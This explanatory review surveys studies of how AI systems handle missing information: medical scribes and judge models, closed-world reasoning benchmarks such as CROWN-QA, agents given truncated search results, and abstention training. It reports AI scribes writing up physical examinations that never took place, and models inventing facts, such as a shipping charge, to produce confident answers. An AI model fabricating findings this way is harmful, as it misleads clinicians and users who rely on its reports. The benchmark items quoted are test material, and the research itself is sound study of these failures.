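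In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes, and at least one omission survived in 15.4%. These rates depend heavily on how strict the review is. When the researchers gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Fox works at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools.

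Two of the three scribes also filled gaps by writing up physical examinations for telephone consultations, presenting what patients reported as the doctor's findings. In one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribes seem to have added these sections because clinical notes usually have them.

The second paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tests whether another model can catch omissions. Companies often use a model as a judge to read the transcript and the note and flag problems.

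### Building notes with a known omission

To test a judge, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They could not make these by deleting facts from doctors' own notes in public datasets, because those notes were already incomplete. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note.

Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and further model calls checked the list. On consultations the researchers wrote themselves, this method found 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed. A model then used its lists to correct the doctors' notes, but 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

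Each of the 500 pairs consists of a corrected note and a copy with one error. The error is an omission (a missing fact) in 298 pairs and a commission (an added or altered fact) in the other 202.

Omissions were hard to create because clinical notes are repetitive. Of the 1,791 facts the researchers found in the notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of models accepted only 71. Among the 55 failures, 29 still contained a trace of the fact and 28 no longer read naturally. In 18, the deletion had also removed another fact. Some attempts failed because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history.

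The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals. The main tests used 293 omission pairs. In 150 of them the fact is gone completely, in 86 a fragment remains, and in 57 the note still states the fact somewhere else.

### What the judges detected

The first measure is paired discrimination. The judge assesses the two notes in a pair separately, and the measure is

P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(both score the same)

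A judge that can't tell the notes apart gets a paired discrimination of 0.5. One judge gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of omission pairs and the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585.

The researchers tested eight designs for the judge, using GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79–0.94 on commissions and 0.50–0.63 on omissions. The low omission scores are unsurprising for the four designs that didn't instruct the judge to look for omissions, but the four that did reached only 0.54–0.63.

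In practice, a judge sees one note and has no corrected copy to compare it with. Judging notes this way, the best of the eight designs in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission (the detection rate) and 6.5% of complete notes (the false-alarm rate), a difference that could be due to chance.

Most remedies changed how readily the judge flagged notes but had little effect on its ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones. When a yes-or-no judge was also told to check for completeness, detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score lowered both rates. Using eight answers from the judge was only slightly better than using one, and a program that rewrote the prompts produced no gain on new notes.

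Composo's production judge had been instructed that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. The false-alarm rate was still 12.1%, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable.

### Listing the facts first

A larger improvement came from listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one. One test note lacked a positive Murphy's sign, a sharp pain when the patient breathes in while the doctor presses below the right ribs. It suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The best of the eight designs passed this note in all three runs, but the new procedure caught the omission:

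1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. Murphy's sign is on the list.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the others by how much their loss would matter. It grades Murphy's sign as critical.
3. The judge receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It marks Murphy's sign as absent.
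4. Another model call looks again for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact, and here there are none.
5. A fixed rule flags the note because a critical fact is absent.

Fox, who reviewed the note without knowing either judge's decision, agreed that the finding was missing. Across the benchmark, this procedure detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The detection rate was 39.7% for omissions graded as critical.

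The second version uses a single prompt produced by the automatic rewriting program. It instructs the judge to mentally list the important facts before checking the note. With reasoning turned off, the judge detected 23.0% of omissions with 21.9% false alarms. With reasoning set to high and a rule that flagged notes scoring below 10 in at least two of three runs, it detected 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms.

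One run of this prompt costs about 5 cents and three cost about 14 cents, compared with 45 cents for the longer procedure. The longer procedure identifies the missing fact, so the doctor doesn't have to reread the whole transcript. Fox and colleagues describe the single prompt's flag as just a number, although the prompt they print also includes an instruction to list omissions.

### Why a list helps

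The list replaces one open question, "Is anything missing?", with many specific questions about what is present, such as "Does the note record a positive Murphy's sign?" The judge can answer each specific question by searching the note, whereas the open question doesn't tell it what to look for. The experiments don't test the attention hypothesis from AbsenceBench, and the results would look the same if the judge failed to think of the right facts.

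Giving the judge the list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On a held-out part of the benchmark, a judge without the list had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt while still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an overall score. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

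The single prompt's results are weaker evidence that making a list helps, because a plain prompt that asked about accuracy and completeness did equally well in the paired test when given the same amount of reasoning (0.670 against 0.669). The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt could also match the detection rate.

The advantage of the longer procedure also depends on the judge. When asked only for a score, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms, although its reasoning could not be fully turned off. On the held-out notes, the plain Gemini judge detected 16.5%, while the longer procedure with Gemini as the checker detected 22.1%, both with 2.1% false alarms. A list may therefore be less necessary with a better judge.

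### Scribes' notes and human reviewers

Each constructed note has one planted error. Fox and colleagues also tested the judges on 261 of the scribes' notes from *One note in three*, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error.

| Judge | Constructed notes: detection | Constructed notes: false alarms | Scribes' notes: detection | Scribes' notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
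| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| List with separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both list-based methods had far more false alarms on the scribes' notes, which lacked more of the listed facts. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the earlier review could have missed omissions. The single prompt detected 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms when the researchers changed its rule to flag only scores below 8. They chose this cutoff using the same notes, so the result would probably be worse on new ones.

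People miss many omissions too. The researchers did not test human reviewers, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. In another cited study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. These tasks are too different to show whether people or models are better at finding omissions, but the first study suggests that people, unlike the models, don't find omissions harder to catch than factual errors.

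Independent evidence also suggests that AI scribes leave things out. Their notes did especially poorly on thoroughness in an evaluation reported in the American College of Physicians' *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

The evidence for the remedy comes mainly from people with a commercial interest in it. Composo makes evaluation tools, and the researchers designed the longer procedure themselves. Fox designed the study, ran the experiments and served as the medical reviewer. He reviewed ten cases where the longer procedure and the best plain judge disagreed, and sided with the longer procedure in all ten. He did not know which verdict came from which judge, but he knew what the study was meant to show. An outside clinician reviewed 12 of the scribe errors from the first paper and confirmed them all, but no outsider reviewed the judges'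 verdicts.

The researchers disclose this interest and have released the benchmark, prompts and verdicts on the constructed notes, so others can repeat those tests. Their results also reflect poorly on Composo's production judge, which scored 0.518 on omissions in the paired test.

Fox and colleagues cite related studies that give some independent evidence of the problem. DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found that models judging the completeness of medical chatbots' answers did little better than chance, and that changing the prompt mostly shifted the threshold for calling an answer complete. In a non-medical test by Chen and colleagues (2026), models reviewing a list of acceptable answers caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a study of mental-health chatbots, but they used a different task and measure.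 These studies concern the weakness of judges, so they provide little evidence about how well the longer procedure works.

### Where the list fails

If a note no longer records Murphy's sign under the examination but still mentions it in the assessment, a check for the fact will find it. The longer procedure flagged none of the 57 notes with such a restatement, and the single prompt flagged four. Whether the misses are failures is debatable, because a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact. Excluding these notes raises detection to about 31% for the longer procedure and 44% for the single prompt. The researchers reply that the surviving mention is usually under a different heading, so a doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it.

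A list of facts from the transcript also can't reveal an invented examination, because the examination isn't on the list. The longer procedure therefore needs a second judge to check for false additions.

Someone also has to decide which facts matter. Fox compares two patients with blood in their urine whose notes both omit a recent holiday. The omission hardly matters for the patient who went to France, but the other went to Lake Malawi, where fresh water can carry the parasite that causes schistosomiasis, a possible cause of the bleeding. A list that left out holidays would miss the Lake Malawi trip, but a rule that flags every moderately important omission would flag too many notes. When the researchers extended the rule to facts graded as supporting, detection rose to 59.0% and false alarms to 35.7%.

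Sometimes there is no list of the facts a note should contain. If the doctor never asked about allergies, a note can match the transcript perfectly and still lack this information. A standard checklist would help only if it included allergies. Similarly, a checklist for meeting minutes might show that a vote is missing, but it couldn't recover the result, and it would raise a false alarm if the committee had never voted.

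## When a missing entry justifies the answer "no"

If a committee's minutes record no vote, the secretary may have left it out, or the committee may never have voted. Which is more likely depends on how likely the secretary was to record a vote. If she always recorded them, the missing entry is good evidence that the committee didn't vote, and "I don't know" would be too cautious.

### How much a failed search shows

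Let H be the claim that a conference published a paper on some subject, and let d be the probability that a search finds the paper if it exists. Assume that the search never returns a paper that doesn't exist. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(H | nothing found) = P(H)(1 − d) / [P(H)(1 − d) + 1 − P(H)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a paper exists. If a keyword search would find an existing paper 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If we instead check an index that would list an existing paper 99% of the time, a missing entry lowers the probability to 0.005/0.505, or about 1%.

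A failed search is evidence of absence unless it had no chance of finding the thing, as when someone looks for a planet in another galaxy with the naked eye. This contradicts the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but it follows from how probabilities work. The probability before a search is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding a paper would raise the probability that it exists, finding nothing must lower it. Logic textbooks traditionally treat the "argument from ignorance", which rejects a claim because nobody has shown it to be true, as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that some of these arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

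The starting probability matters too. If the paper had only a 1% chance of existing, that chance is just 0.8% after even the poor keyword search finds nothing. Several weak searches can also give stronger evidence than one. If five independent searches each had a 20% chance of finding the paper if it existed, and all found nothing, they would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 25%. Repeating the same search five times adds no evidence beyond the first.

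Estimating d is usually the hard part. PhantomBench assumes that d is high when it treats a name as invented because a vast collection of text doesn't contain it. But d can be close to zero for people who left few written records.

### Closed and open worlds

Database theory has two conventions for missing entries. The closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out in 1978, treats anything the database doesn't list as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

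*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database entry that gives Marie Curie's citizenship as Polish. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". Neither convention works for every question. Under the open-world assumption, a database that stores only positive facts can never support the answer "no". Under the closed-world assumption, this entry would lead to the wrong answer that Curie was not a French citizen.

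In Bayesian terms, the closed-world assumption sets d to 1. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes it similarly, as the assumption that a proof would have been found if one existed.

A database can also treat only some of its contents as complete. If its editors declare the list of Curie's advisees complete, a program can conclude that she did not advise Louis de Broglie. A count can also show that a list is complete. If a reliable source gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the database has 218, nobody is missing. Without such information, some systems treat an entry that lists at least one item of a kind as listing them all. This works for birthplaces, but it would give the wrong answer about Curie's citizenship.

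### Changing only the source's coverage

A language model rarely receives a formal statement of what its source covers, so it has to work this out from the text. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark called CROWN-QA to test this. In one example, a user asks whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, a fictional conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same list of titles each time, none containing that phrase, but the description of the list changes.

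| Description of the list | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | No |
| Official index of the main track | Unknown |

The index of the main track is complete, but the paper could have appeared in another track. If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence, "no" is correct only if the source is complete for S(E) and

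S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Under-closure, the opposite error to over-closure, is answering "unknown" when the source justifies "no". The over-closure rate is the share of cases whose correct answer is "unknown" that the model answers with "no". The under-closure rate is the share of cases whose correct answer is "no" that it answers with "unknown".

The main part of CROWN-QA consists of 2,500 pairs on subjects such as student records, grant rules and medical contraindications. Both members of a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, but the source justifies "no" in only one of them. The other source is incomplete in half the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the rest. A model that always gave the same answer would get one member of every pair right, so Min and colleagues also report how often a model gets both right. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the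 time.

They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the over-closure and under-closure rates for six prompts.

| Prompt | Qwen: over | Qwen: under | Gemma: over | Gemma: under | Haiku: over | Haiku: under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37.2% | 21.6% | 76.0% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Rule stated | 26.9% | 13.2% | 44.6% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 24.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
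| Rule and caution | 13.0% | 30.6% | 31.0% | 6.8% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8% | 42.3% | 51.8% | 2.0% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| Certificate | 20.4% | 14.0% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 13.3% | 11.0% |

With the default prompt, all three models made over-closure errors more often than under-closure errors. Gemma answered both members of a pair correctly only 23.2% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

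The default prompt may exaggerate the problem. Models had to decide whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" and choose between two labels, "CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE" and "UNKNOWN", which the prompt didn't define. When the prompt stated the rule, the share of pairs that each model got right rose by 17 to 27 percentage points. Some of the errors under the default prompt may therefore come from the undefined labels. But even with the rule stated, Gemma answered "no" in 44.6% of the cases where it should have answered "unknown".

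### When the type of source is the only clue

The models did better when the source was complete for the wrong scope than when it was incomplete. With the default prompt, Haiku got 69.0% of the wrong-scope pairs right but only 26.1% of the others.

The cases were hardest when only the source's name implied that the source was incomplete. One question asks whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The evidence is a list of three other titles, taken from either the "master index" of the proceedings or their "highlights digest". A highlights digest omits most papers, so the correct answer for the digest is "unknown".

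Under the default, rule, reasoning and certificate prompts, the models correctly answered "no" for 82.4–100% of the complete sources of this kind, but correctly answered "unknown" for only 0–27.9% of the incomplete ones. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. With it, the models got 95–100% of pairs right when the text stated whether the list was complete, but only 6–15% when they had to infer this from the type of source. They could evidently apply the rule, but rarely took "highlights digest" as a sign that titles might be missing.

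Some of the labels are open to dispute. The text says that the master index lists these three titles, but not that it lists only these, so a cautious reader might answer "unknown" there too. The sources treated as incomplete include an "activity feed" and an "update bulletin", which could mention every paper. Min and colleagues set the correct answers by rule and checked a sample by hand, so it is unclear how consistently people would agree with those answers.

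This doesn't explain why the models treated the two kinds of source so similarly. With the rule stated, Haiku answered "no" for 82.4% of the complete sources and 72.1% of the incomplete ones. Gemma answered "no" for every source of both kinds, with or without the rule. Whatever the right label for a digest is, a reader should be less confident that the paper doesn't exist when it is missing from a "highlights digest" than when it is missing from a "master index".

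One possible cause is that ordinary writing often implies that a list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Marie Curie brings her daughters Irène and Eve to school. Most readers would assume she had no other children, although the sentence doesn't say so. A model that learned this convention from its training text might apply it to a digest, where the convention doesn't hold. CROWN-QA doesn't test this explanation.

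### Reasoning, caution and certificates

Min and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly shift errors between over-closure and under-closure without removing them. With the caution prompt, which told the model to answer "unknown" if it was unsure about the source, Qwen's over-closure fell from 26.9% to 13.0%. But its under-closure rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, and it got fewer pairs right. Gemma benefited from the same prompt, since its over-closure fell by 13.6 points and its under-closure rose by only 1.4.

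The self-check prompt had the model review its first answer. This prompt gave the highest score when a model had to recognise from a source's type that it was incomplete, with Qwen answering "unknown" in 57.7% of these cases. But for complete sources, Qwen's share of correct "no" answers fell from 89.7% to 53.8%.

The conclusion understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the rule alone, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs answered correctly from 60.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 67.1% to 79.8% for Haiku and from 50.5% to 70.9% for Gemma. Neither type of error increased much for any model. However, Qwen's accuracy improved when the text described the source's completeness directly but fell by 11.1 points on sources that were complete for the wrong scope.

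To find out where the errors arise, Min and colleagues had the models fill in a "certificate" with three fields: the scope of the question, what the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is complete for the question. A program then found the first wrong field in each incorrect certificate.

| Model | Scope of the question | Coverage of the evidence | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
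| Gemma-4-12B | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |

The first mistake was most often in describing what the source covered. When Gemma described both scopes correctly, it almost never drew the wrong conclusion. This suggests that Gemma would gain more from reading the source better than from reasoning better, although a model's written certificate may not reflect how it reached its answer. A reviewer could also use the certificate to check what the model thought the source covered, which they couldn't tell from a bare "no".

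Some of the texts prominently mention a complete source other than the one shown to the model. On these texts, adding step-by-step reasoning to the certificate lowered accuracy by 29.8 points for Qwen and 37.2 points for Haiku, but raised it by 19.9 points for Gemma. Perhaps Qwen and Haiku were more likely to apply the mention of completeness to the wrong list when they reasoned at length.

### Real documents

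Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of questions from real documents. Half of the sets use conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. The model receives the full title indexes of two collections, the index of only one, or a selection of titles from both. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Model and prompt | Both indexes ("no") | One index ("unknown") | Selected titles ("unknown") |
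|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rule stated | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemma, rule stated | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| Haiku, rule stated | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |

Without reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to everything and Gemma answered "no" to almost everything. Reasoning nearly solved the problem of a missing collection but left many errors on the selected titles. In Min and colleagues' tests on the proceedings, no model was more accurate on the selected titles than on the single index, whichever prompt they used.

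A small model can handle this difficulty, however. With the certificate prompt, Qwen correctly answered 93.2% of the questions with both indexes and 91.7% of those with selected titles. With the same prompt, Haiku correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions with selected titles, and Gemma 1.9%.

The other half of the sets come from drug labels. One question asks whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, one subsection, or the label's highlights, which state that they don't contain all the information needed to use the drug. With reasoning, the models were right at least 94.8% of the time for the whole section, every time for the subsection and at least 85.0% for the highlights. These results suggest an explicit warning makes a large difference. But the questions only ask whether a phrase appears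 in a section, so they don't show whether a model can safely tell a doctor that a drug has no such risk.

### When the prompt states the rule for missing facts

Some models make the opposite error when the prompt declares a source complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents each of 320 scenarios under three rules for missing facts. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the scenario doesn't include its approval status. The claim that Service F may go into production is therefore "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. The third rule applies the closed-world assumption only to properties that the prompt lists as complete.

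The models had the most trouble with this third rule. When the property was on the list, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" 62.2% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57.0%. Both always correctly answered "unknown" when the property was not on the list. The errors carried over into decisions. When the right action was to deny a request, DeepSeek asked for more information 21.8% of the time and Mistral 23.4%.

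Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes on the same scenarios, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. Still, "unknown" is an understandable answer in some of these cases, because the rule depends only on the property being asked about. "May go into production" can count as false even if the approval it depends on remains open. Belardinelli and colleagues generated their scenarios from templates and say the results measure rule-following, not general reasoning. The contrast with CROWN-QA could therefore come from the models, the format or the way the text expresses completeness.

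### Newer models and incomplete search results

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B are small, and Haiku is Anthropic's lightweight model, so CROWN-QA doesn't show how the strongest models would do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest models on a related problem in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. A user asks an agent, a model that can act through software tools, to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match, but the search tool returns only one.

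The newest models respond to an explicit sign that a list may be incomplete. Across 16 tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra went ahead in 93–100% of runs when nothing indicated a second reservation, but in only 3–14% when the result included a note that other reservations might match. Thirty-five older or smaller agents went ahead in 79% of runs with or without the note.

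When the tool gives no sign that results may be missing, the agents' mistake is partly due to the tool. Its description was identical to that of a tool that returns every match, so an agent that trusted the description had no way to know that a record was missing. Zhao and colleagues also examined real lookup tools that limit the number of results, and about two in five gave no indication that more might exist.

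Disclosing a limit may not be enough if the notice is in the wrong place. When only the tool's description mentioned the limit, the three newest models still acted in 38–81% of runs. Styles and Miller (2026) report a similar failure on office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited*. The search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions say so, but an agent that receives five calendar events may treat them as the full set. They found that frontier models still occasionally make this mistake, although the best one completes 98% of the tasks.

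These experiments use either explicit limits or no sign of a limit, so they don't settle whether the newest models would recognise a "highlights digest" as incomplete.

### "No" and "unknown" as matters of degree

CROWN-QA has only two labels, while Bayes' rule gives a probability. The benchmark gives the same label to a digest that includes 5% of papers and one that includes 95%, but a paper's absence from the second is much stronger evidence that it doesn't exist. If the probability that the paper exists starts at one half, its absence lowers that probability to about 49% for the first digest and 5% for the second.

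The labels also don't account for how likely the paper was to exist before the search. "Structured prompt plans" is an unusual phrase. If the chance that some title contained it was 1%, "almost certainly not" would be a sensible answer even after a search of the 5% digest. But the digest would add almost nothing to that confidence, and the CROWN-QA labels are based only on whether the source justifies a "no". A model could therefore lose points for an answer that is very probably true.

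A test could avoid this by stating how many papers each source includes and asking for a probability. It could then check whether the model's probability falls by about the right amount as coverage rises. How low the probability must be to justify "no" depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Someone looking for a paper might accept a 1% risk of missing it, but a pharmacist checking a list of dangerous drug interactions probably shouldn't accept the same risk.

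## Questions and sources that do not contain enough to answer

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave a model a word problem about a man named Jones and 14 items, and asked for the total in dollars. The problem didn't include a price. The model replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information.

That reply is correct, but the model could have been more helpful by asking for the price or answering that the total is 14p dollars, where p is the price of one item. It could also have assumed a price of $5 and answered $70, but it would need to state the assumption so the reader could correct it. Otherwise it would be confidently filling a gap in the question with a guess.

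*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this ranking into a training reward. A model earns 1.0 for asking for the missing information, 0.6 for giving a formula and 0.3 for abstaining. It loses 0.3 for answering from a stated assumption and 1.0 for inventing the information without saying so. The exact values are a judgment call, and a formula may be more useful than a question if the user can't reply.

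### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets and ran it on 20 models. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sorted into six types, along with answerable ones for comparison.

| Type | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, or experts disagree | When will the next large earthquake hit Tokyo? |
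| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the world record now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Which city is the nicest to live in? |
| Underspecified context | The problem lacks a necessary detail | What dose should a dog of unstated weight get? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | Who is the president? (no country given) |

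Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science questions from problems in three existing tests, including GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They chose problems that gave some information before the final question, copied them and deleted everything before that question. The Jones problem would become "What is the total in dollars?" This removes far more than a price, so a person would notice the gap at once. A medical dataset in the benchmark was made in a similar way, by deleting all the information about the patient.

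The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on the medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference to the average scores of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

These results are from 2025 and cover even older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more useful because they can show the effect of a type of training.

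### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. They compared a DeepSeek R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics, where reasoning training had made them more accurate.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens had a similar effect. The model solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained just as often as before on one set of word problems and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

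Two pairs of models are a small sample. The scoring could also be biased, because the small Llama model that judged whether each reply was an abstention had a label in its prompt stating whether the tested model should have abstained. The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. But the same judge scored both versions of each model, so its errors probably don't explain the whole fall.

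Tong and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the reward is the cause. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on answerable problems only, rewarding correct final answers, so the model was never rewarded for declining to answer. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 37% to 65%. On 274 problems that lacked a necessary condition, its score for handling the gap fell from 22.8 to 8.7.

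They then trained another copy on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems lacked a condition. To make these problems, a model drew a graph of the steps from the given facts to the answer, picked a fact that the solution needed, and removed or altered it. It then rewrote the problem to read naturally. The copy trained on this mixture with the rewards described above scored 51.7 on the incomplete problems and 64% on AIME. A model can therefore get better at mathematics without getting worse at handling gaps.

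Simpler training that rewarded "I don't know" scored 48.7 on incomplete problems, about 3 points below training with more detailed rewards. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary school problems more, to 88.0%, compared with 91.5% for the detailed rewards and 93.9% for training on answerable problems alone. The 3-point gap may overstate the benefit of the detailed rewards, because the benchmark classifies replies the same way the training did.

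### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning often expressed uncertainty even when the final answer didn't. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this mismatch in five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the prompt, they told the model not to make additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

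The models still failed often, in two ways. In a problem about the savings from buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model invented a $9.99 shipping and handling charge and gave a definite answer. In other cases the model never finished. One model was asked to calculate with an operation ⊗ that the problem didn't define, and it kept returning to the missing definition and trying new interpretations until it ran out of space.

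On 284 unanswerable problems, two models failed to finish more often than they invented an answer. Qwen3-8B abstained on 47.2%, invented an answer to 16.6% and failed to finish on 36.3%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama 8B abstained on 16.9%, invented an answer to 27.8% and failed to finish on 55.3%. A low abstention rate on such problems therefore doesn't mean that the model invented answers to all the rest.

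To find out whether the models had noticed the gap, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and demanded an answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model abstained correctly at one of these points. They also asked the model at the same points why the question was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. The second result is weaker evidence because the request reveals that there is a gap.

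They also trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and usually exceeded 80% by the end. By then the model may have written "the problem lacks sufficient information" several times, so the probes could be detecting doubts already stated in the text.

The signal was still useful. When the probe indicated a gap, Liu and colleagues inserted an instruction saying that the problem might lack information and encouraged the model to stop early. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 47.2% to 75.3%, with no loss of accuracy on answerable problems. When they stopped the reasoning early without the instruction, unfinished cases fell from 36.3% to 10.6%, but invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%. Stopping a model early can therefore lead it to invent answers to problems it would otherwise have left unfinished.

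*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, by Renjie Gu and colleagues, measures noticing and abstaining separately. A judge model reads the reasoning to see whether it mentions the missing information, and then reads the reply to see whether the model abstained. The share of noticed gaps on which the model abstains is

abstention at detection = questions noticed and abstained on / questions noticed

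In one problem, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The question is how many slices are left, but the problem doesn't include the original number. On questions like this, what Gu and colleagues call frontier models abstained only 18.6% to 41.4% of the time. The lowest figure matches that of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which was not at the frontier in 2026.

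Gu and colleagues' remedy is a training method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first lists what the problem provides, checks whether anything is missing, and writes either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. They taught two models this format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct abstentions. The table compares the method with the unchanged models and with a prompt that told the model to check for missing information first.

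| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
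| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

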